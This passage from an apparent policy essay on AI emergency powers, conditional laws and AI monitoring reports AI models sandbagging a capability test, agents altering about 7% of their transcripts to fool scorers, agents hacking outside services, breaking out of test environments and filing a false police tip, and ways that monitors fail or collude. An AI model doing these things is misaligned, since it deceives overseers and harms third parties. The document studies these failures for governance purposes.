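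Undoing the order took much longer than issuing it. Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday. On 26 June the department let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that there were more than 100 of them. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked more harmless requests. If an automatic trigger had 18 false alarms in 50 years and took 18 days to reset each time, it would keep a service offline for a total of about 11 months.

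Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) points out that the department kept the right to reimpose the controls but set no criteria for doing so and promised no notice, hearing or appeal. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) noted that the government had still not published the framework for reviewing advanced models that Trump had called for in June. A company that wants to avoid another shutdown therefore has little guidance beyond what officials tell it privately.

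The episode is strong evidence that a government can decide within a day, but weaker evidence that it could stop a hostile AI. Officials knew which company to call, and the company obeyed. The order also dealt with who could use the models, so it would not have affected an AI already running on stolen computers.

Two members of Congress, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, have since proposed a power designed for AI. They introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, according to Yona's *Bipartisan Bill Seeks ‘Kill Switch’ for Frontier AI Models After Cyber Incident*. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order developers to slow or shut down their most advanced models after a catastrophic incident, according to TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026). The Act would give officials a clearer legal basis than export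 law, but they could not use it against an AI that stayed hidden until it was ready to take over.

### Emergency powers and their limits

Civil libertarians object more broadly to giving officials such powers. *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers* (Frazier, 2026) warns that fear of catastrophic AI will make it normal for officials to invoke emergency powers before any emergency occurs. This objection is hard to avoid, because a government that hopes to stop a takeover has to act before the damage is obvious.

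Governments have often used such powers against people who posed no threat. In February 1942 President Roosevelt authorised the army to exclude anyone it chose from military areas. His order named no ethnic group, but the army used it to remove about 120,000 people of Japanese descent, most of them American citizens, from their homes. A federal commission concluded four decades later that military necessity had not justified the removal. The French government declared a state of emergency after the terrorist attacks in Paris in November 2015, and within two weeks it had placed 24 climate activists under house arrest. It kept renewing the emergency for two years and then moved several of the powers into ordinary law.

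Governments could abuse an AI emergency in similar ways. A government that can switch off a model based on secret evidence could use the same power against a company that criticised it or a service its opponents relied on. Even officials who never abused the power would gain influence from it. Kessler told Congress that AI companies now know his bureau has tools to limit their models if they don't follow the government's voluntary process.

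Defenders of emergency powers usually propose expiry dates, but governments can renew the powers routinely. An American national emergency lapses unless the president renews it each year, and presidents have renewed the one declared over Iran in November 1979 every year since. The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed making each renewal harder than the last. A simple majority of the legislature could extend an emergency at first, but later extensions would need 60%, then 70%, then 80%. A government could then act quickly on day one but would find it difficult to keep the powers without broad support.

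Independent review can also restrain officials, even after they have acted. Canada's Emergencies Act requires Parliament to vote soon after the government declares an emergency, and requires a public inquiry afterwards. The government used the Act in February 2022 against protesters who had blocked central Ottawa and several border crossings, and ended the emergency after nine days. The inquiry concluded that the government had met the legal test, but a federal court ruled in 2024 that it had not. These reviews came too late for people whose bank accounts the government had frozen, but they forced ministers to explain their reasons and gave future ministers cause for caution.

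A narrow power is easier to review and harder to abuse. Permission to disconnect a listed data centre for three days is much less dangerous than permission to take "all necessary measures". But officials with only narrow powers may find they lack the one they need. The US Treasury's change of plan in the 2008 financial crisis, for example, depended on a broad law. A legislature could allow for surprises by letting officials take any reversible measure for a few days and requiring approval for anything longer or more destructive.

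None of these limits would have slowed the government on 12 June. American judges already issue temporary restraining orders without hearing the other side when waiting would cause irreparable harm. These orders normally expire within 14 days unless the judge extends them. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that the letter applied "until further notice". With a 14-day limit, the government would have had to justify the order to a judge by 26 June, and the models would still have gone offline on the first night.

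A hostile AI could stay quiet until the restrictions expired, so a law could require the judge to review inspection results before letting the machines reconnect. The law could also compensate companies for shutdowns that turned out to be unnecessary, which would make officials less afraid to act on an uncertain warning and give them a financial reason not to act on a flimsy one.

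## Conditional laws and red lines agreed in advance

An official with emergency powers still has to decide during a crisis whether it justifies using them. Legislators can settle part of that question beforehand by passing a *conditional law*, whose duties begin only once a stated condition is met. Governments and companies can make similar promises about *red lines*, which are capabilities or behaviours that must not occur, or that must bring a stated response if they do. Unlike an automatic trigger, such a rule usually requires someone to declare that the condition has been met before anyone has to act.

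### The parts of a conditional rule

A complete rule has five elements: a condition, a way to measure it, a body that declares it met, a duty that follows, and a penalty for ignoring the duty. Suppose a town bans garden watering whenever its reservoir is less than 40% full. A gauge measures the level, the water company announces the ban, residents stop watering, and anyone who doesn't pays a fine. The town can debate the rule in a wet year, so nobody needs to vote during a drought. But if the gauge is broken, or the company's managers delay the ban because they want to water their own gardens, the debate starts again when the water is low.

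David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the problem that such rules could address in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, industries and habits depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. In one of his examples, an early twentieth-century royal commission on motor cars thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads.

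*Adaptive AI Laws*, by Penn State law professor Skladany, proposes conditional laws as a possible solution. Legislators would write rules for several possible futures, and each rule would take effect only if its conditions were met. For example, extra unemployment benefits would begin only if AI destroyed many jobs. A senator who doubts that this will happen could still vote for the law, since it would cost little if she is right. AI companies would also know in advance which rules they might face.

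Conditional laws help institutions act in time more than they help them know what to watch for. If the royal commission had drafted one, it would probably have set a limit on dust. Lawmakers can reduce the risk of watching for the wrong thing by choosing conditions that matter in many possible futures. For instance, an AI that could copy itself to new computers without permission would be harder to control, whatever it was trying to do.

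### Promises without common limits

Companies wrote the first conditional rules for advanced AI. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The policy tied safeguards to levels of dangerous capability. For example, if a model could help people make biological weapons, Anthropic had to add stricter protection against misuse and against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic (2026) reports that it activated these safeguards in May 2025 and that the policy had led it to develop better filters for dangerous content. So at least one conditional promise has worked roughly as intended.

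At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI developers promised to set thresholds beyond which severe risks would be intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) notes that 27 countries and the EU signed a separate statement in Seoul, and that the thresholds defined so far are largely qualitative. Governments were supposed to agree on common red lines at the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. TVC News reports that the Paris summit "went the other way", and that Britain refused to sign the declaration partly because it offered too little practical clarity.

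Campaigners tried again that September with the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which more than 300 prominent people have signed. It urges governments to agree on enforceable red lines by the end of 2026. The organisers don't endorse a particular list, but their examples include bans on AI systems that can replicate themselves without human authorisation and on systems that people can't immediately switch off. National governments would punish violations, and an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency could check compliance. The organisers' timetable is more modest, with 2026 ending in a UN resolution or a ministerial statement that opens negotiations. Less than four weeks before the deadline, governments have not reached an agreement.

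In September 2026, leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, which the Finnish president's office published. They want UN members to explore an institution that could "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Crossing a threshold would trigger only a meeting, so governments would still have to decide how to respond after the warning.

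The Paris Call of 9 November 2026 sets no common limits. *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) lists nine governments and nine companies as signatories, while *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists six countries and ten companies. The companies promised to build mechanisms for shutting down models under their control, including during training and internal use, but the signatories did not agree on when to use them. The signatories also recognised the value of classifying incidents in the same way, which could eventually provide a shared condition for shutdown. The French Center for AI Safety, which helps run the Global Call, said the declaration lacked teeth. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

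### Treaties and laws

Some proposed treaties use a condition to end restrictions instead of to start them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that countries start with transparency measures and build up to restrictions on research that contributes to the most advanced AI. Those restrictions would last until AI development was no longer catastrophically dangerous. If governments then took two years to agree that this condition had been met, the restrictions would stay in place during the delay, whereas the same delay in triggering restrictions would mean two years without a response.

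Such a treaty needs a clear way to end, or its members may argue about how to end it. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) surveys possible conditions for relaxing the limits. It also warns that the great powers might comply mainly to protect their reputations.

The laws in force carry real penalties but demand little of developers. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. California's law, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and follow it. All developers covered by the law must report a critical safety incident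 within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's similar RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027.

| Instrument | Condition | Measurement | Who declares it met | Duty | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company frameworks | Dangerous capabilities | Mostly the company's tests | The company | Safeguards, sometimes a halt | Usually only bad publicity |
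| Seoul commitments (2024) | Thresholds that each company sets | Each company's choice | The company | Don't develop or deploy the model | None |
| Global Call (2025) | Left to negotiators | Proposed independent audits | Left to negotiators | Obey the prohibition | Proposed national penalties |
| Superintelligence treaty (proposed) | Danger has passed | Left to later judgement | The treaty's members | Restrictions end | Diplomacy and sanctions for violations |
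| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ training operations | Developer's calculation | Developer notifies, and the Commission can designate models | Evaluate, reduce risks, report | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher |
| California law | More than 10²⁶ training operations | Developer's calculation | Nobody, as duties apply directly | Publish a framework, report incidents | Up to $1 million per violation |
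| Paris Call (2026) | None | Common methods still to come | Nobody | Maintain a way to shut models down | None |

Neither the EU nor California requires a company to stop training when a model reaches a particular level of ability. Companies' own frameworks contain the strictest duties, but the companies mostly judge for themselves whether those duties apply.

### A rule that suspends training

Suppose a legislature wants to stop companies from training more capable models once AI can do much of the work of AI research by itself. It orders an independent laboratory to test each model, while it is still being trained, on 200 new research tasks that would each take a skilled person a week. If a model completes at least half without help, the developer must suspend training until a government agency approves its safeguards. A company that continues training anyway pays a fine of 10% of its annual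 revenue.

The response time starts when a model first becomes able to pass the test. The table gives plausible durations for a basic version of the rule and for a faster one, in which tests are weekly and a passing score suspends training while the agency reviews the result.

| Step | Basic rule | Faster rule |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the next scheduled test | 15 days on average | 3½ days on average |
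| Run and score the test | 5 days | 5 days |
| Send the result to the agency | 2 days | No delay |
| Agency declares the condition met | 7 days | No delay |
| Stop training and secure the model | 1 day | 1 day |
| Total | 30 days | 9½ days |

Half of the basic rule's delay comes from waiting for a test, so testing more often would save more time than speeding up the agency. Both versions would be fast enough for a three-month window but not for a three-day one. If a court let the company keep training during a 60-day appeal, the basic rule would take 90 days, nearly the whole three months.

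Chance also affects the result. A model that could complete 53% of such tasks on average would still score below half on about 18% of tests. A company that could run the test three times and report only the lowest score would have about a 45% chance of avoiding the suspension. The law would therefore have to count every result. A lower threshold would catch more of the dangerous models, but would also suspend more harmless ones.

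Suspending training would not disable the model that had just passed. Employees could still run thousands of copies of it unless the law also restricted internal use. If the model had already escaped, the suspension would not contain it. A rule like this would mainly help prevent a hostile AI from becoming powerful, and people would need other measures to stop one that already was.

### Thresholds that go out of date

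Lawmakers like computing power as a condition because developers can calculate it before they finish training, and nobody has to interpret a test. But the computing power needed for a given ability keeps falling. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on many mathematics and coding tests. DeepSeek had trained the underlying model with about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a third of the EU's threshold.

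If better methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, then after about two years and one month a developer could match a model trained at the EU's threshold with a tenth of the operations. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* similarly concludes that even a treaty cap below the computing power developers commonly use would not pause progress, because better data and algorithms would keep improving the models.

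The European Commission can change the EU AI Act's computation threshold without a new law, and can also designate a model that falls below it as risky. This makes the Act more flexible than a fixed threshold would, but officials still have to notice that the threshold is wrong. Lowering it every year would have a drawback, because the rules would gradually reach smaller companies and universities.

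Tests of ability go out of date too. Anthropic found that its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those results weren't enough to show that the risk was high. The company supported a longer laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

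An agreement can become obsolete even if everyone obeys it. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause between two rival countries that could each cheat in secret. Chips keep accumulating during the pause, so the longer it lasts, the faster a cheating country could catch up with the frozen frontier and the less time its rival would have to respond. Suppose catching up would take 12 months at the start, and the available computing power doubles each year. After two years it would take three months, if research speeds up in proportion. Inspectors who need four months to detect cheating and organise a response would be fast enough at first but too slow by then. In one of Gan's examples, cooperation remains worthwhile for 18.9 months. That figure depends on his assumptions, but in general, unless the members also limit chips, they have to make their inspections faster as the pause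 goes on.

### Staying just below the line

Companies can obey a threshold and still defeat its purpose. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of AI chips that exceeded certain limits, including one on how fast chips exchange data. Nvidia soon began selling a version of its A100 chip that exchanged data at two-thirds of the original speed. It later did much the same with its faster H100, and DeepSeek used 2,048 of the resulting H800 chips to train the model behind R1. The US government extended the restrictions to these modified chips in October 2023, a year after setting the limits.

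An AI system might do something similar. In 2024, Apollo Research let Claude 3.5 Sonnet find information that a high score on an arithmetic test would lead its developers to remove some of its abilities. The model answered about a third of the questions correctly, compared with nearly all of them when it had a reason to do well. The test was artificial and the model is now old, but the setup was a small conditional rule, and the model evaded it. Bengio and colleagues report that models have since become more likely to distinguish tests from real use.

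Companies also have reasons to interpret borderline results in their own favor. Williams and Freund note that under Anthropic's old policy, declaring that a model had reached a higher threshold could have meant very expensive safeguards or even a pause, which gave the company an incentive not to do so. A fine can counter that incentive only if it is large and likely enough. If a suspension would cost a company $500 million, a $1 million fine would not deter it, even if it were certain to be caught. A fine of 3% of $50 billion in revenue would be $1.5 billion, which would deter the same company if it thought its chance of paying was more than one in three.

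Skladany's preferred remedy is a sliding scale. In the example above, the law could require outside monitoring at a score of 30%, restrictions on internal use at 40% and a suspension at 50%. A company would then gain less by keeping a model's score at 49%. The lower steps would also give the agency practice, and perhaps some warning, before it had to impose a suspension, the most expensive step.

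### Anthropic drops its pause commitment

Anthropic's original policy said that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety measures fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The company removed this commitment on 24 February 2026. It kept its existing safeguards and promised to publish regular reports on its models' risks and a list of nonbinding safety goals.

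Anthropic gave several reasons for easing its safety restrictions. It had struggled to tell whether a model had definitely passed a threshold, which left it with a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act. It had hoped that governments would be ready to help by the time the risks grew, but politics had moved towards competition and growth. It said some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company, citing a RAND report that called the highest level of protection for model weights "currently not possible". It also argued that if it paused alone, less careful developers could take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research. One executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

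Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments. Some concluded that no AI company's safety promises can be relied on. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but are more forgiving. They had never thought a pause likely, and they point out that an earlier version already let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. They prefer an honest retreat to a promise the company would not keep. But they also think that a pause would have been a credible warning to everyone else, and that a company which blames the lack of common rules should push harder for them.

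That last criticism is persuasive. Anthropic's reasons are good arguments against relying on a single company to stop, but most of them would not apply to a law that also bound its competitors. Its pause commitment was also unusually easy to withdraw, because Anthropic had written the condition, interpreted the tests and faced no fine. The commitment never had to work in an emergency, so its removal is weak evidence about whether a company under a legal duty would obey.

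Legal backing for a company's promise makes a difference only if the company can't rewrite it. California can now fine a large developer for breaking its own safety framework, but the developer may change the framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four further revisions between April and July 2026. Frequent revision can keep thresholds up to date, but it also gives the company more opportunities to loosen them.

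### Arguing about the condition instead

Critics can fairly object that conditional rules only shift the argument from whether to act to whether the condition holds. Anthropic's February policy, for example, set a threshold at AI that could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. METR's later estimates of the speed-up at Anthropic fell on both sides of that threshold, and their baseline was the period just before October 2025, not 2018–2024. Two honest experts could disagree from these estimates about whether a model had reached the threshold.

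Having no agreed condition can be worse, as RAND found in exercises with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each session, 15 to 20 officials played a cabinet. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model the government had backed, for large-scale cyberattacks. The officials struggled to say when the attacks went from a routine problem to a national crisis, and spent time debating what they faced instead of responding to it.

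The government also had no reliable way to assess the model independently, so it depended on the developer's own account of the risks. Acting against the developer would have meant admitting that the government had backed a dangerous product. In the second turn, a competitor released an equally capable model with few safeguards and let anyone download its weights. Pressure on FlowGPT's developer could no longer solve the problem, and international negotiations were too slow to help during the crisis.

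The exercises are good evidence that officials lose time when nobody has defined an emergency, but weaker evidence that a definition would have helped, because the players never tried the same scenario with a definition in place. A threshold based on FlowGPT alone, for instance, would have missed the second model.

Even a disputed condition can save a lot of time. An EU law that passes at first reading takes 17 months on average, whereas the basic training rule would take 30 days, or 90 with an appeal. The dispute is narrower because one agency has to decide a question of fact, and the parties have already agreed on what follows. When the World Health Organization's emergency committee split over Covid-19 on 23 January 2020, it took another week to agree that the outbreak was an international emergency. Many governments still waited until March to take drastic measures, because the declaration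 didn't oblige them to act.

A legislature can reduce the delay further by deciding in advance what happens when it is unclear whether a model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic added its biological safeguards as a precaution when it could not show that they were unnecessary. This was practical because filters burden a company much less than a pause does. If training must stop whenever a company can't prove that a model is below the threshold, the company has a reason to settle the question quickly, whereas it has a reason to prolong the question if training continues until the agency proves the opposite. Stopping by default would sometimes halt safe and valuable work, so it makes most sense for suspensions that are short or that guard against an irreversible loss of control.

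A condition based on a date leaves almost nothing to dispute. *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) recommends default rules that take effect if an agency misses a deadline. Congress did this for hazardous waste in 1984, when it banned the burial of many untreated wastes after certain dates unless the Environmental Protection Agency had set standards for them. But a deadline only tracks time, and a dangerous model might arrive before it.

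Legislators also have to pass these rules before they need them. Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026), in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, asked 24 American experts to rate 11 kinds of measure over three rounds. The experts rated mandatory safety standards and government restrictions among the least promising, and thought comprehensive federal action unlikely within five to ten years. They answered in early 2025, and politicians have since become more interested. Kornbluh describes a framework from Senator Mark Kelly under which agencies would define hazard levels for AI, covering dangers including loss of control, and set the safeguards required at each level.

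Kelly's plan would give the agencies six months to publish these standards. If Congress took up such a bill in January 2027 and passed it in 13 months, as it did the Dodd-Frank Act, the standards would be ready in about August 2028. Lifland and colleagues expect AI that can replace a company's human researchers by the end of 2027.

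## Whether defence at machine speed must be handed to AI

A rule that suspends training after 30 days cannot stop an attack that succeeds in minutes, and neither can an official who needs two days to sign an order. Some people conclude that only an AI could stop such an attack. Their argument has three premises.

1. Some attacks finish before a person can react.
2. Only an automated defence can act in time to stop them.
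3. An automated defence able to beat an advanced AI must itself be an advanced AI.

If the argument is right, defenders must trust an advanced AI with power, and people could avoid defeat by one AI only by depending on another.

### Weak points in the argument

The first premise is true of many steps in an attack but of few whole attacks. Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi (2026), in *Governing at Machine Speed*, cite the 27 seconds that the fastest intruder CrowdStrike recorded took to reach a second machine. They argue correctly that nobody could notice an alert, assess it and cut off access in that time, but an intruder who has just reached a second machine has rarely achieved much. The OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face lasted several days. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, quotes a report in which OpenAI estimates that its present monitoring system, which wasn't running at the time,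 would have alerted the security team "more than a day before" the break-in. The first premise is more plausible for an AI that prepares in secret and then needs only a quick final step.

Premise 2 leaves out defences that are in place before the attack starts. For example, the owners of machines with Microsoft's patch didn't need to react to the Slammer worm.

Some defences work without outsmarting the attacker, though Premise 3 treats defence as a contest of intelligence. A bank vault can stop a clever burglar, and no program can send data through an unplugged cable. Intelligence matters more when an attack looks like ordinary work. A simple filter can block a known virus, but it may not be able to tell whether an agent copying customer records is making a backup or stealing them.

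Even then, the defender may not need to be as capable as the attacker. In 2023 Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues at Redwood Research, a safety research group, had GPT-4 write programs and try to hide flaws in some of them. The weaker GPT-3.5 picked the most suspicious programs for people to inspect, which worked better than simpler methods. Nobody knows how much weaker the checking model could be before this stopped working.

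The conclusion also depends on how much authority the defender needs. An AI that can disconnect one server for an hour requires much less trust than one that can shut down a power grid.

### Four degrees of delegation

People can delegate a decision to a machine to four degrees. The machine can advise, leaving a person to decide and act. It can prepare an action and wait for approval. It can act unless a person stops it. Or it can act alone, and people learn of the action afterwards. The table gives examples of each, many of which use fixed rules rather than modern AI.

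| Degree | Missile defence | Network defence |
|---|---|---|
| Advises | Software identifies aircraft for an officer (minutes) | Software ranks alerts for an analyst (minutes to hours) |
| Acts after approval | Interceptors against intercontinental missiles (up to about 30 minutes) | Disconnecting an important server (minutes) |
| Acts unless stopped | A ship's Phalanx gun in automatic mode (seconds) | Restarting a computer to install a fix unless the user postpones it (minutes) |
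| Acts alone | Systems that protect tanks from rockets (under a second) | Blocking a known malicious file (under a second) |

How much of a defence must be automated depends largely on the speed of the threat. An intercontinental missile flies for about half an hour, which gives soldiers time to approve the launch of an interceptor. A radar 20 metres above the sea can first detect a missile flying five metres above the water when it is about 28 kilometres away. At 300 metres a second, the missile arrives in about 90 seconds, and at 1,000 metres a second in under 30. The Phalanx gun can hit it only in roughly the last kilometre and a half, which the slower missile crosses in five seconds. The crew therefore switch the gun to automatic beforehand. They can still turn it off, but they have almost no time to correct a mistake.

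AI monitors that watch other AI agents are moving towards the bottom of the table. Taylor and colleagues describe blocking an agent's action before it causes harm as a core approach to safety, and say that developers now commonly use a language model as the monitor. A monitor that blocks actions without asking anyone acts alone, but it has power only over the agent it watches.

A heavy workload can leave more decisions to the AI system without anyone choosing that. Suppose an analyst needs two minutes to judge each alert. Twenty alerts a day take 40 minutes, but 1,000 alerts from an attack would take more than 33 hours, so the analyst would have to ignore most of them or approve them unread. If the system acts after two minutes unless the analyst objects, and 20 alerts arrive together, the analyst can properly review only one before the other 19 actions go ahead.

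Human approval can add little to a machine's judgement even when there is only one alert to assess. During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, an American Patriot missile battery classified a returning British Tornado jet as an enemy missile. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen aboard the jet. British investigators found that the crew's training had taught them to react quickly and to trust the system.

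### Johnson's case for human judgement

Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, opposes handing such decisions to machines in war. His main argument concerns orientation, the stage of Boyd's cycle in which people make sense of what they observe. Machine-learning systems find patterns in past data, so they do well at stable tasks with plenty of examples, such as logistics. In war, the data may be scarce or planted by the enemy, who is also trying to change the rules. Almost no data exists on how leaders behave in a nuclear war, so a system would have to learn from simulations. People can look for the best explanation of something they have never seen, as Petrov did when he asked why anyone would start a war with five missiles.

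Johnson also expects automation to cause new errors. A system in an unfamiliar situation may report an attack that isn't happening, and the reaction could start a real conflict. When fast systems are closely connected, a small mistake can spread before anyone has time to intervene. Keeping a person in charge may not help much, because people tend to defer to machines (automation bias), especially when they are stressed and short of time. Johnson doubts that armies could limit AI to minor decisions, since a mistake by one small unit can affect a whole war.

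Michael Raska, a military analyst in Singapore, responds to such critics in RSIS's *Will AI-Driven “Super-OODA Loops” Revolutionise Military Strategy and Operations?* (2025). He points out that people already can't keep up with the information they receive. Ukrainian forces use AI to search drone footage in seconds, a task that might take people hours. Raska expects that within two decades automated systems will handle the fastest decisions, such as intercepting hypersonic missiles, under rules that people set beforehand. He accepts that these systems could mistake civilians for threats or decoys for real targets. He argues well that speed is valuable, but he doesn't show that a fast system would understand what it sees.

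Progress in AI is a better reply to Johnson, who was writing in July 2022, a few months before ChatGPT, mainly about systems trained for narrow tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 has since planned research experiments more efficiently than human experts, so it is now much harder to argue that machines can't cope with new problems, though an enemy can still feed them false data.

Humans also get orientation wrong. In July 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner about seven minutes after it took off, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's computers correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but crew members who expected an attack misread the data and reported that it was descending towards them. Since the Patriot crew had trusted a machine that was wrong, neither always trusting the machine nor always trusting the person would have prevented both disasters.

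Johnson's argument is most persuasive for decisions about what a country will fight for or when it should make peace. It is much less persuasive for disconnecting a server for ten minutes, where a mistake does little harm and the right choice doesn't depend on anyone's values. Human experience would also be less useful against a hostile AI, because nobody has ever fought one.

### How reliable AI monitors are

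According to AISI, developers typically have one advanced AI agent watch another by reading its actions and the reasoning it writes while planning them. OpenAI's estimate that its monitor would have given a day's warning is encouraging, but OpenAI was judging its own system and already knew what the monitor needed to find.

The agents in that incident also tried to tamper with the evidence. Henry reports that METR found they had researched how to "spoof, edit, or delete their own transcripts" because they thought a scorer would read them. METR also found that they had altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The changes it found were all small, but it could not rule out better forgeries that it had missed.

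The reasoning that AI models write out is also becoming less informative. Brodsky (2026) reports in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* that monitors with little other evidence can miss misbehaviour when this reasoning looks innocent. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic says in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

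Researchers are therefore trying to read what happens inside a model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method that uses two copies of the model being studied. The first copy learns to describe the model's internal activity, a long list of numbers, in ordinary words. The second learns to turn those words back into the numbers. If the result closely matches the original list, the description must have kept much of the list's information. Using this method, Anthropic found cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested but didn't say so.

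The training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not directly reward truthful descriptions, so a convincing description could still be misleading. Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools, but Lindsey's team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that AI companies moved quickly to contain their agents after the incidents of summer 2026, but that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with AI's capabilities. An AI defender with the power to act immediately would depend on that ability.

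### A defender with the attacker's faults

A second monitor helps much less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. If two monitors each miss 10% of attacks and their mistakes are independent, only 1% of attacks get past both. If half of each monitor's misses come from a shared fault and the rest are independent, about 5.3% get past both, more than five times as many. Adding more monitors with the same fault would never bring the figure below 5%, because the attacks that exploit the fault would get past all of them.

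Two copies of one model are especially likely to share faults, because they have the same weights. An attacker that is a copy of the defender could also test versions of an attack on itself in private and keep only those it failed to notice. In the worst case, both copies would have the same hidden goal, and the defender would let the attack through on purpose.

Identical defenders can fail together, and this has already happened with ordinary software. On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its security software and crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but airlines cancelled flights, hospitals postponed appointments, and staff had to repair many of the machines by hand. The software could do so much damage because it had deep access to each computer, which it needed to protect the machine.

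Buying the defender from a different company should reduce the problem but may not remove it. *Suspicious Minds* (Winter and O'Keefe, 2026) lists 2026 incidents involving agents from three developers. OpenAI's agents attacked the software service RubyGems as well as Hugging Face. Anthropic's agents ran commands on outside servers and sent a false tip to a real police department. Google's Gemini broke out of a test environment and hacked several companies.

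Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) traces the company's incidents partly to two faults in its models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. An AI defender with the second fault might shut down a hospital's network to keep one intruder out. But these incidents are weak evidence that a defender would side with an attacker. Most happened during security tests in which the agents were trying to break into something, and in Anthropic's case the company had deliberately removed the models' cyber safeguards.

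### Teams of AI agents

A large network would probably need many AI defenders, each with its own job. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues found in *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) that such a team can behave less safely than one agent running on the same model.

In the main experiment, agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The agents had to catch at least 95% of cases while spending no more than $1,000 per patient on average, which was impossible. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 people to meet the detection target, and that brought the average cost across all 100 patients to at least $1,445. The agents therefore had to miss the target or exceed the budget.

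In some runs a single agent did the whole job, and in others a manager divided it among eight programmers. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and only one point for the less capable Sonnet 4.6. But in a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points.

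The sepsis teams did worse largely because of diffusion of responsibility, which also makes people in a crowd less likely to help a stranger. Each programmer kept to its own part. The teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, to discover that it missed patients, or to fix the problem once they knew. In a statistical analysis, these three differences accounted for about 84% of the gap. The evidence was weaker for the news task. The analysis also relied on an AI monitor, because another Claude model judged what the agents did by reading their transcripts.

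Group chats and mutual reviews did not reliably help, even when the researchers told reviewers to focus on safety. The best remedy was to have the manager write a safety document for everyone and to make one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole system, with permission to change anyone's work. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models and did not study network defence, so the gap might be much larger or smaller there. The remedy also works by giving one agent more power than the others, which makes a fault in that agent more dangerous.

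### Rivals who shorten each other's time

Governments may also delegate more than they want to because a rival is doing so. If one army requires a person's approval and the other does not, the first may lose before the approval arrives. Each army fears this, so both may drop the requirement even if each would prefer that both kept it.

An agreement to keep people in charge is hard to check, because an approval step can be a software setting that a rival can't see and an operator can change in seconds. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but they announced no way to verify compliance.

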